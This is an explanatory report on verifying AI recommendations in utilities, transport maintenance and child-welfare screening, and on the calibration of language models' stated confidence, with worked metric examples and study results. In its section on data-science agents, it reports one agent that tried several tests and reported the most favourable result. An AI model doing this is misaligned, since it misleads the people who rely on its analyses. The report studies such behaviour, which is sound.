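# Checking AI recommendations in operational decisions without relying on the model's stated confidence

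## What is an AI-informed operational decision, and what does checking it involve?

An AI-informed operational decision is a routine choice about where to send a crew, a spare part or a caseworker that an organisation bases partly on the output of a model. Water utilities use such models to choose which pipes to dig up, transport operators to choose which machines to take out of service, and welfare agencies to choose which reports to investigate. A person usually signs off on the choice, but often works from a list that the model has already sorted, and the list is usually too long for anyone to look into every case. Checking a recommendation means using a source other than the model to find out whether it was right.

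*Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, quotes an international standard on systems assurance that defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" and calls for stronger grounds when people depend more heavily on a system. A label reading "95% sure" is a ground for acting only once someone has compared earlier labels of the same kind with what happened.

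### Pipes, compressors and children

In 2014, the city of Flint, Michigan, changed its water source without treating the new water against corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into the drinking water. Officials then had to find the hazardous service lines, the buried pipes that connect each home to the water main. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a model built to help find them. The model uses property data for 55,893 parcels, water tests, old city records and the results of earlier inspections to compute the probability that each home's line is hazardous, and the city can rank homes by that probability. If a crew digs up a line that turns out to be copper, the city wastes about half the $5,000 that a contractor received for a full replacement. If nobody digs up a lead line, it stays in use and endangers the residents' health. The ground truth, meaning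 what was actually the case as established by a source other than the model, is the metal the crew finds in the trench.

A prediction of machine failure also has to come early enough to act on. Trains on the Porto metro carry a compressor unit that, according to *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023), is among the equipment that most often causes cancelled trips. Sensors record its air pressures, oil temperature and motor current, and a model checks the readings for signs of a developing failure. The operator must then decide whether to take the train out of service. In the data behind *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction* (2025), an air leak began at 10:19 one morning in June 2022, and the existing warning on the driver's panel came on 67 minutes later, at 11:26, so a model has to detect the leak sooner than that. The record of actual failures comes from maintenance reports,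 which list only two for the whole dataset.

In the remaining case, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of suspected child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have used a risk score alongside their own expertise (Allegheny County, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). The score estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Under the 2019 rules, investigation is the default when the score is above 17 and the referral includes a child of 16 or under, and a supervisor who disagrees must document the reason (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*).

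Vaithianathan and colleagues concede that true rates of maltreatment are very difficult, if not impossible, to determine, so the tool predicts court-ordered removal as a proxy for harm. Removal also depends on what caseworkers and judges do. Comparing the scores with later removals therefore tests whether the model predicts removals, but testing whether it predicts harm requires other data.

### Models that compute and models that write

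All of these are predictive models, which compute a number from a fixed set of inputs using a rule that their developers fitted to past cases. A March 2025 fact sheet from the EPA, the US environmental regulator, lists home age, property tax, income, location and earlier test results as typical inputs for models that predict where lead pipes are. Anyone with access can compare thousands of the computed numbers with actual outcomes.

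A language model reads records and writes text. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated environment in which language-model agents answer maintenance questions about cooling equipment, using 2.3 million sensor readings and about 4,200 work orders. One question asks for a chiller's predicted energy use in a given week of April 2020. The chiller was not running in the days before, so its power readings are all zero, and the benchmark's experts want the agent to answer that there is not enough data for a forecast. A forecasting formula would return a number from those zeros anyway. A language model has the advantage that it can decline to answer, but it can also write a fluent paragraph around an unsupported figure, which may look as competent as a correct refusal.

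The two kinds of model are also used together. One agent in AssetOpsBench runs a forecasting model as a tool and reports the result in prose. A percentage in a written recommendation may therefore come from a calculation, or the language model may have written it without calculating anything.

### Three numbers that look alike

Suppose a maintenance planner receives the line "Replace the bearing on pump 14 (90%)". The 90% could be any of three things.

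A stated confidence is the probability a language model gives, in words or numbers, that its own answer is right. The model generates this estimate the same way it generates the rest of its text, and the estimate is often too high.

The model's stated confidence could be a score, the number a predictive model computes for a case. Some scores are probabilities, such as a 90% chance that a bearing fails within a month. Others only rank cases. In Allegheny County, each score from 1 to 20 covers five percent of referrals, so a 20 puts a child in the top five percent for predicted risk. The score is not the probability of removal, so a 20 does not mean that removal is certain and a 10 does not mean that it has a 50% chance.

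It could also be the accuracy that a developer claims for the product. Such a figure describes a batch of past cases, so it would be the same for pump 14 as for pump 15. It also doesn't show which kind of accuracy the developer measured. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, includes one airline's claim that its predictive maintenance prompts are valid more than 95% of the time. That figure covers only the prompts the system issued, so it could be true even if most failures occurred without one. The choice of test cases also affects the figure. Vaithianathan and colleagues report that the first published figure for the Allegheny tool was too high because siblings could be split between the data used to train the model and the data used to test it.

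All three are self-reports, because each comes from the model or from the people who built or bought it.

### Calibration and discrimination

Probabilities can be judged on two different qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely probabilities match frequencies. If they are well calibrated, about 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% turn out true. Discrimination is how well a score separates the cases that turn out true from those that do not.

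If 300 of 1,000 pipes are bad, a model that gives every pipe a 30% probability of being bad is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of those pipes are bad. But it is useless for ranking because every pipe is tied. A model that gives each bad pipe a 2% probability and each good pipe 1% has badly wrong probabilities, but a crew that works down its list will dig up all 300 bad pipes before any good ones.

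Which property matters depends on the decision. A manager with money for exactly 200 digs needs only the right order, but one who has to decide how many digs to budget for, or whether a particular pipe is worth risking $2,500 on, needs accurate probabilities.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC in some sources). It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration has its own measure, and several other measures mix discrimination and calibration or depend on the threshold the user chooses. These measures are easiest to understand using one invented set of numbers.

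### A hundred pipes

A model scores 100 pipes, and a crew then opens all of them. (No utility would do this, which is a large part of the difficulty in practice.)

| Model score | Pipes | Found to be lead | Share lead | Gap between score and share | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 5.00 |
| 0.40 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 7.20 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 3.70 |
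| All | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | | 15.90 |

Of the 100 pipes, 30 are lead, so the base rate, the share of real cases in the whole population, is 30%. Suppose the utility flags every pipe that scores above 0.50. It flags 20 pipes, and 14 of them are lead. The hit rate, which statisticians call precision, is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 14/20, or 70%. Recall is the share of all real cases that the utility flagged, here 14/30, or 47%, which means it missed 16 lead pipes.

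If the utility lowers the threshold to include the 0.40 group, it digs 50 holes and finds 26 lead pipes. The hit rate falls to 52% and recall rises to 87%, even though the model hasn't changed. A buyer therefore needs the developer to report both figures and the threshold.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between probability and observed frequency, weighted by the size of each group:

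ECE = (20/100 × 0.20) + (30/100 × 0.00) + (50/100 × 0.02) = 0.05

The Brier score is the average, over all the pipes, of the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for lead, 0 for anything else). In the top group, 14 lead pipes contribute (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 each and 6 others contribute (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81 each, for a total of 5.00. The three groups together total 15.90, so the Brier score is 0.159, where lower is better. A pipe that is not lead adds 81 times as much to the total at a probability of 0.90 as at 0.10, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

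Comparing all 30 × 70 pairs of a lead pipe with a non-lead pipe gives an AUROC of 0.80.

The useless model, which assigns 0.30 to everything, has an ECE of exactly 0, better than the 0.05 above, so anyone who chose between the two on calibration error alone would choose the wrong one. The useless model's Brier score of 0.21 and AUROC of 0.5 are both worse, and a crew picking 20 pipes from its list would expect to find 6 that are lead instead of 14.

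Conversely, calibration scores can improve without improving the decision. Suppose the developer notices that the 0.90 group is overconfident and relabels it 0.70. The ECE drops from 0.05 to 0.01 and the Brier score improves slightly, to 0.151. But the pipes stay in the same order, so the crew will dig the same 20 holes with the same result.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be misleading. With the threshold at 0.50, the model is right about 78 of the 100 pipes (14 flagged and 64 unflagged). A rule that never flags a pipe would be right about 70. If only 2 of the 100 pipes were lead, that rule would be 98% accurate but would find neither of them.

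The utility can calculate the hit rate from the 20 holes it was going to dig anyway. Recall, ECE, the Brier score and the AUROC also require outcomes for the unflagged pipes, or for a random sample of them.

### What makes a check independent

A check is independent when its errors do not come from the same data, model or people as the recommendation's. Two sources that make the same errors will agree even when they are wrong, so their agreement is very little evidence that the recommendation is right.

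Shared data is the easiest kind of dependence to overlook. Testing the model's output against Flint's old service line records, kept on index cards and hand-marked maps, would have been easy but not independent, because the model already used those records as an input. An error in the records could have carried over into the model's output, and the comparison would then have missed it. The records contained errors. Among the homes in one early round of digging, they indicated lead at only 40%, but Abernethy and colleagues report that crews found it in 165 of 171 excavations.

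Sometimes a second source only repeats the first. Sohail (2026), in *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification*, compared two snapshots of New York State's public inventory. For about 43,000 New York City addresses, the earlier snapshot listed a model's classification for the customer's part of the pipe and left the public part blank. Fourteen months later, the public part had the same value. Someone reading the later file would see matching entries for two parts with different owners, even though only one determination had ever been made.

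A helicopter gearbox, by contrast, can be checked by taking it apart. Military Times' *US Army turns to predictive maintenance to cut mishaps* (2023) reports that after abnormal tail rotor vibrations on a Black Hawk, the Army concluded that a gearbox was failing. Mechanics took the gearbox apart and judged it to be within hours of catastrophic failure. Their inspection was a separate check on the vibration data, because a faulty sensor could have caused a false alarm but not the wear they saw in the metal.

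People can also carry a model's error into the check. An investigator who knows that a family scored 20 may look harder, or interpret ambiguous conditions in the kitchen differently, and the finding will then partly reflect the score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explain that the county withholds the score from investigators and the courts, and the Associated Press (2017) reported that the purpose was to avoid biasing them. It is harder to keep incentives from affecting a check. Sohail points out that the vendor that sold a pipe model is the party best placed to validate it, and that the utility has little reason to pay for a check that could invalidate an inventory it has already filed.

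Some checks are more independent than others. Vaithianathan and colleagues tested the Allegheny score against injury records from the local children's hospital. These records are a better test than removals because they come from outside the child welfare system, but they are still only a partial measure of abuse.

### Right once, right often enough, or useful

A check can answer one of three questions, and people often take the answer to one for the answer to another.

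Taking the gearbox apart showed whether the recommendation was right for that gearbox, but not how many sound gearboxes the same method flags as failing or how many failing ones it misses.

*Is the model right often enough?* Answering this requires many cases, including some the model did not flag, and a judgment about what counts as enough. At Flint's price of $2,500 per needless dig, digging at the top 20 pipes in the table removes 14 lead lines and spends $15,000 on 6 needless digs. Digging at the next 30 removes 12 more lines and spends another $45,000 on 18 needless digs. The hit rate and recall describe this tradeoff, but whether to accept it depends on what removing a lead line is worth.

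*Does acting on the recommendations improve results?* An accurate model can still change nothing if staff ignore it, would have done the same without it, or have no useful action to take. Checking this means comparing results with what would have happened without the model. Allegheny County paid for that evaluation separately from the validation of its score. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) examined, among other things, whether a larger fraction of the children whom screeners sent for investigation turned out to need further action once the tool was in use. According to the county, the evaluation compared about 31,000 children referred before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 referred after. It was not a randomised trial, so other changes over the same years could have affected the result.

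Organisations often do not reach this last question. GAO found that the US military services could give examples of accidents that predictive maintenance may have prevented, including one involving an Apache helicopter whose gearbox was perhaps hours from failure. Except for the Navy, the services generally had no dedicated measures of whether predictive maintenance improved results overall. Army officials said they had neither a specific metric nor enough historical data to show that it had improved readiness.

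## How far can a model's stated confidence be trusted?

Researchers usually test stated confidence by asking a model questions with known answers and having it give the probability that each of its answers is right. They then compare these probabilities with the share of answers that were right. The probabilities are usually too high, but the size of the error varies a lot between models and kinds of question, and on easy questions the probabilities are often too low.

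In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put six sets of questions to 11 models. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and got 79% of them right. The team registered its analysis plan in advance, which limits the room for picking a flattering analysis afterwards. Five of the models were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer (o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4), and six were chat models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), an earlier test of five models on 10,000 reasoning problems, also found overconfidence. Most stated confidences were above 0.90, although accuracy varied considerably.

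The nine-point gap is an average over much larger errors in both directions. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, GPT-4o's confidence averaged 86% but it got 36% right, while o3's confidence averaged 82% and it got 97% right. Subtracting nine points from every confidence figure would have corrected little of GPT-4o's overconfidence and made o3's underconfidence worse.

### The hard-easy effect

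Michael and colleagues built one of their question sets, LifeEval, to test how difficulty alone affects confidence. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability for any guess. Widening the margin makes the question easier without changing anything else.

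With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Psychologists found in the 1970s that people are also too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect.

From the hardest questions to the easiest, the real probability rose by 82 points and confidence by only 46. A straight line through those two averages is

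stated confidence ≈ 29% + 0.56 × real probability

and the two sides are equal at about 66%. It would be convenient if the models were overconfident below 66% and underconfident above it on every task, but they aren't. On a set of true-or-false trivia questions, all 11 models got between 69% and 86% right, and ten of them were still overconfident. A correction that suits one kind of question can therefore be wrong for another.

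The reasoning models did much better than the chat models on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Their confidence also followed the real probability more closely (a correlation of 0.94 against 0.48). Part of this advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public. The researchers had another model read the written reasoning, and it found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% of those from o3. Excluding every response with any sign of the tables gives an average ECE of 0.044 against 0.133, but leaves only 35 to 45 questions for each of those three models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence of good calibration without the tables, since it clearly used them in only one response and still had an ECE of 0.040.

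The advantage didn't extend to every task. In another set, the models judged ready-made answers, 52% of which were correct. Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model, gave them an average confidence of 96%. o3 averaged 54%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02, although a low ECE doesn't show that o3 could tell correct answers from false ones.

### Why a Brier score needs unpacking

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions, written for the study and kept private so that the answers could not be in a model's training data. A quarter are spatial puzzles, a quarter are calculations, and a quarter ask for the word at a given place in a well-known book. The rest ask for details that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each of the 15 models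 answered every question three times.

The Brier scores ran from 0.103, for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% every time is right a quarter of the time, and so scores

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser. This doesn't show that their confidence figures were worthless, because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right half the time and states 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.25. That is worse than the guesser's score, even though the model gets twice as many answers right.

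The score can be split into parts:

Brier score = p(1 − p) + miscalibration − separation

Here p is the share of answers that are right. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Separation is the average squared gap between those shares and p, so it is large when high-confidence answers are right much more often than low-confidence ones. For the hundred pipes in the earlier table, the sum is 0.210 + 0.008 − 0.059 = 0.159.

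A model whose stated confidence on every question equalled its overall accuracy, p, would have no miscalibration and no separation, and would score p(1 − p). This score is a fairer baseline than the guesser's. The last column below gives it for seven of the models, calculated from their accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Score if it always stated its overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
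| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the guesser but better than its own yardstick, so its confidence did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed. Nearly all its stated confidence levels were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it would have scored far better by stating 55% every time. The two leaders reached equal scores in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more from getting answers right, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained more from stating lower confidence on the answers it got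 wrong.

A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. One volunteer is too few to generalize from, but the result suggests that 0.103 is a good score on this set.

A newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated. Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models, which are a generation older. Size was a better guide, since the larger model in each family and generation generally had the lower Brier score.

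### Agents that review finished work

An agent is a language model that works through a task using tools such as file search. It may take dozens of steps, where answering a question takes one, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can predict their own success on 100 programming tasks, each requiring changes to several files of an existing codebase. One copy of a model wrote the fix, called a patch, and another copy of the same model estimated the probability that the patch worked. Automated tests then determined whether it did.

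| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before the work | Predicted from the finished patch | Predicted after a search for bugs | AUROC, finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.55 |

The AUROC matters more here than the size of the overconfidence, because a manager could still use inflated confidence scores to decide which patches to inspect first if the scores ranked the patches correctly. With an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58, the ranking is close to random. The 95% intervals are wide (0.46 to 0.70 for GPT, 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude), so the data are compatible with either a modest ability to tell good patches from bad or none.

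Suppose a manager accepted every patch with a predicted success of 70% or more. The three models together solved 84 of 300 tasks and failed 216. In the ordinary review, 72% of the failed patches, or about 156, had a predicted success of at least 70%. Even if all 84 working patches also met the threshold, only 84 of the 240 accepted patches would work, or 35%. If the manager accepted every patch without review, 28% would work.

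Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, rather than whether the patch was correct, made the predictions less inflated. In one task, a patch that later failed added a missing identifier to a list of fields in a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct because the added line looked like the lines around it. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function would drop the field and gave the patch 25%.

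The average effect was smaller than in that case. For GPT, the bug search lowered the predictions by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, which brought them closer to the real success rate but did not better separate good patches from bad ones. For Claude, it lowered them by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones. That difference would be useful if real, but with so few successes it could be chance. The bug search also cost more than twice as much, at $0.52 per patch against $0.23.

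The researchers also asked for predictions one quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the work. Claude's average prediction dropped from 58% to 17% over that span, but it dropped more on the tasks Claude went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). An operator who stopped jobs when confidence dropped would have stopped slightly more of the ones that were going to succeed.

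The test has two limitations. The reviewers could read files but could not run code. A programmer's agent normally can, and running the code's tests would probably help more than any amount of reading. The tasks were also hard, and the hard-easy effect predicts large overconfidence on hard tasks, so the same agents' stated confidence might be more accurate on routine ones.

A data analysis is harder to grade than a patch because there is no set of tests it must pass. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) instead measured whether conclusions were stable. GPT-5.2-Codex analysed 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The researchers repeated every analysis 100 times with changes that should not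 matter to a competent analyst, such as renamed columns, and another 100 times on shuffled data, in which no relationship was left to find.

A supervising agent then read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeats would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual share of more positive repeats at 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70, whatever the actual share.

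These correlations concern how stable a conclusion is, and a stable conclusion can still be wrong. They matter to anyone who acts on a single run of an analysis. A single run could produce a yes on any of the 11 datasets, although six failed at least one of the researchers' two checks. The agent sometimes found strong relationships even in the shuffled data, because it either misread statistical significance or tried several tests and reported the most favourable result.

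### The same answer with a different figure

If stated confidence measured only how likely an answer is to be right, it would not depend on where the answer came from. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on six open-weight models (models anyone can download and run). They showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. They presented the same answer in two ways, once as the model's own earlier reply and once as an answer supplied by the user.

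The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as somebody else's. The average difference was 18 points when they stated a percentage, 27 points when they chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high", and 16 points when the researchers calculated confidence from the model's internal probabilities. The difference varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 and 35 points for the larger Qwen3. So a planner who asks "are you sure?" in the same conversation may get a higher figure than one who pastes the recommendation into a new conversation as somebody else's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend the second method, which brought confidence closer to accuracy in their tests.

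A model's stated confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five small open models answers to trivia questions and asked only for the probability that each answer was correct. Wording could affect these models' confidence more than correctness did. Replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the dataset's standard form raised confidence by 11 points on average, while a correct answer received only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong one. In 22% of these correct-wrong pairs, the correct answer received less.

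Many recommendations contain no percentage, so the reader judges confidence from how firmly the text is written. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate how decisive each step of a reasoning model's working sounded, from 0 to 1. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 63% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems, with an average decisiveness of 0.83. On a set of expert-level questions, it got only 6% right, but its average decisiveness was still 0.68.

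Gani and colleagues mainly asked whether firm language matches the model's internal certainty. They found a poor match, and training for reasoning did not improve it by itself. This finding is less secure than the one about accuracy, because they estimated internal certainty in three ways and the estimates often disagreed.

### Why the figures run high

The best-supported cause is the tuning that turns a base model, trained to predict text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of the same six models on multiple-choice questions. The average ECE, calculated from the models' internal probabilities for each option, was 0.06 for the base versions and 0.22 for the tuned versions in their normal chat format. ECE was higher after tuning in all six models, and most of the increase was present even without the chat format.

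Tuning cannot be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead of reading the models' internal probabilities, the base versions had an average ECE of 0.39, and tuning raised it to 0.61. (Both figures are high partly because the researchers asked about all four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers the models rated were wrong.) The base models' internal probabilities were therefore usable, but the percentages they stated did not reflect them well.

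The reason tuning has this effect is less certain. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reward models, the programs that grade answers during tuning, often gave higher scores to confident answers whether or not they were right. Michael and colleagues suggest that human raters who like an assured tone could also contribute to the effect. Neither group tested its explanation.

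Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, propose a mechanism that would keep confidence high even when developers try to train it down. They sampled answers to mathematics problems from three small reasoning models, and fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with the reward

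reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier penalty, so the model earns most by being right and stating an honest probability. The ECE fell, but the AUROC did not rise. The model shifted its usual figures towards its average accuracy without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Their explanation is that the model learns only from its own outputs during this kind of training. If the model states a confidence value with probability π, the training signal for that value is π times the difference between its expected reward and the average reward. A value that the model almost never states therefore gets almost no signal, even if it is correct. Suppose a model states 0.95 in 99% of its responses to one type of question but is right only 30% of the time. If the other 1% of responses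 state the correct 0.30, the sizes of the two signals add up to about 0.008. If the model stated the two values equally often, the total would be about 0.21, or 25 times as much. With such a weak signal, the model can stay near 0.95 for a long time.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea by training the model on examples with confidence values from the whole range before applying the reward. This improved calibration and discrimination with five training methods. Because removing the supposed cause reduced the problem, the explanation is better supported than most, but so far only for small models.

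The ownership effect is also real in the models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, since nothing changed except where the answer appeared. It explains less about the coding agents' overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review each other's patches on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both may have rated GPT's patches higher because they worked more often. Both reviewers were also overconfident about all the patches, including each other's, so favouring their own work can't be the main reason for their overconfidence.

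Michael and colleagues argue that the hard-easy effect needs no special cause. Any confidence signal that tracks difficulty imperfectly will vary less than accuracy does, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. This accounts for the underconfidence on easy questions, which a trained preference for sounding confident would not predict. But it doesn't explain why confidence tracks difficulty so loosely, or why the models were overconfident on trivia questions that they mostly got right.

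### What the figures are good for

Stated confidence still has some use. Across the question sets that Michael and colleagues used, answers with higher confidence were right more often. Kim and Kang's small models were poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.43, but their stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70, well above guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 did well on questions its developers could not have seen, and its remaining error was underconfidence, with stated confidence below accuracy on all four types of question.

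An organisation with 1,000 written answers and time to check 200 would probably find more errors by starting with the least confident answers than by picking at random, provided its work resembles these tests. Skipping the check on every answer above 90% depends much more on the confidence figures being accurate, and an overconfident model makes most of its mistakes in that range.

It is hard to judge how closely operational work resembles these tests. Forecasting whether a pump will fail within a month somewhat resembles LifeEval, since even a perfect forecaster could give only a probability. But a model can recall life tables from its training data, and no one has published such a table for a particular pump's bearing. The question of what metal a buried pipe is made of is more like the unknowable questions in Confidence Bench. Most models handled those sensibly, stating about 25% confidence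 and being right somewhat more often, but the instructions helped by defining 25 as a random guess among four options. A question about a utility's pipes does not come with four options, and a model that has not seen the local base rate has no obvious figure to fall back on.

The coding tasks are probably the closest match to a maintenance diagnosis, and the confidence figures were worst on them. In both, an agent reads several records, takes many steps and produces a result that looks plausible whether or not it is right. This match is also imperfect, because Kaddour and colleagues' agents solved only about a quarter of their tasks, and an agent that handles mostly routine work orders would face easier ones. Its confidence figures might be less inflated, or even too low, and we can't tell which from the question tests or the coding test.

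The newest large models in these studies, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out before the summer of 2026, so the figures do not cover newer models that a supplier may now be offering. Later models may well be better calibrated, but this can't be assumed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.34, compared with 0.19 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same questions. If a supplier had replaced 2.5 Flash with Flash-Lite, its customers would have been using a less well calibrated model and could not have told from the percentages on the screen.

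## Can confidence figures be corrected with recorded outcomes?

Recorded outcomes can make confidence figures more accurate. If a utility finds that recommendations labelled "90%" were right 60% of the time, it can read the next "90%" as 60%. Rescaling that keeps the cases in the same order can't make the figures better at separating right recommendations from wrong ones. Training the model on outcomes can improve that separation, although it sometimes fails. All these corrections need past cases with known outcomes, and that record is the reason to trust a corrected figure. The utility uses the model's own figure only to choose which past cases to compare with the new one.

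Recorded outcomes are often scarce. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), which tries to estimate whether an agent's whole run will succeed, lists limited labelled data as one of three main difficulties. If about half of a model's recommendations are correct, checking a hundred of them gives an estimate of that share only to within about ten percentage points either way. Measuring accuracy separately for every confidence percentage a model might state would take far more cases than most organisations have.

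### Platt scaling

Platt scaling needs fewer outcomes because it fits one curve to all of them. It turns a stated confidence s into a corrected probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

The curve is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1. Changing b moves all the probabilities up or down, and a controls how much difference a higher stated confidence makes. The procedure is:

1. Collect past recommendations with their stated confidence, and establish whether each was right or wrong.
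2. Set some of these cases aside for testing.
3. On the remaining cases, find the a and b that minimise the sum of −ln(p) over the right recommendations and −ln(1 − p) over the wrong ones. Statistics packages do this under the name logistic regression.
4. Apply the formula to the cases set aside and compare the results with the outcomes.
5. If they agree well enough, use the same a and b for new recommendations.

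Suppose a maintenance team has outcomes for 200 recommendations. The model stated 95% confidence for 100 of them, and 60 were right. It stated 70% for the other 100, and 40 were right. The best fit is a = 3.24 and b = −2.68, which corrects 95% to 60% and 70% to 40%. The same fit corrects 85% to 52%, but that figure depends on the shape of the curve because no past recommendation had a stated confidence of 85%.

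On these 200 cases, the ECE drops from 0.325 to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.60. AUROC depends only on the order of the cases by confidence figure. When a is positive, the formula preserves that order because a higher s always gives a higher p. No other rescaling that preserves the order can improve the AUROC either. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, by Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, reports both effects on Tau2-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks for agents. Platt scaling changed the AUROC by about 0.3 standard errors, which is no detectable change, but it changed a score that also reflects calibration by about 43 standard errors.

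Temperature scaling, another way to rescale confidence, divides a model's internal scores by a single fitted number, but customers who reach a model through a supplier's interface usually can't see those scores. For them, tianpan.co's *Your Model Is Most Wrong When It Sounds Most Sure* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, recommends either Platt scaling or isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Isotonic regression can give neighbouring confidence values the same probability, but it can't reverse their order.

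In a study of AI agents, Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the confidence figures from GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished patches, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Asking the reviewer to search for bugs had only reduced it to 0.30. However, they report the scaling result in one sentence and don't say whether they fitted and tested the curve on different tasks.

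This matters because fitting and scoring on the same tasks would make a very low ECE likely. The best-fitting b makes the average corrected probability equal the share of patches that worked, which was 35%. The original figures barely separated good patches from bad ones, so the curve would be nearly flat and most patches would get a figure close to 35%. On 100 new tasks, even if the true success rate were exactly 35%, the observed share would differ from it by nearly 4 points on average by chance. An ECE of 0.01 is therefore probably too optimistic for new tasks.

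Even if the correction held up, the AUROC would still be 0.58, so a manager would have little idea which patches to inspect first. The corrected figures would show that about two thirds of the patches fail, which helps in deciding whether to use the agent at all, but the manager could learn that by counting failures.

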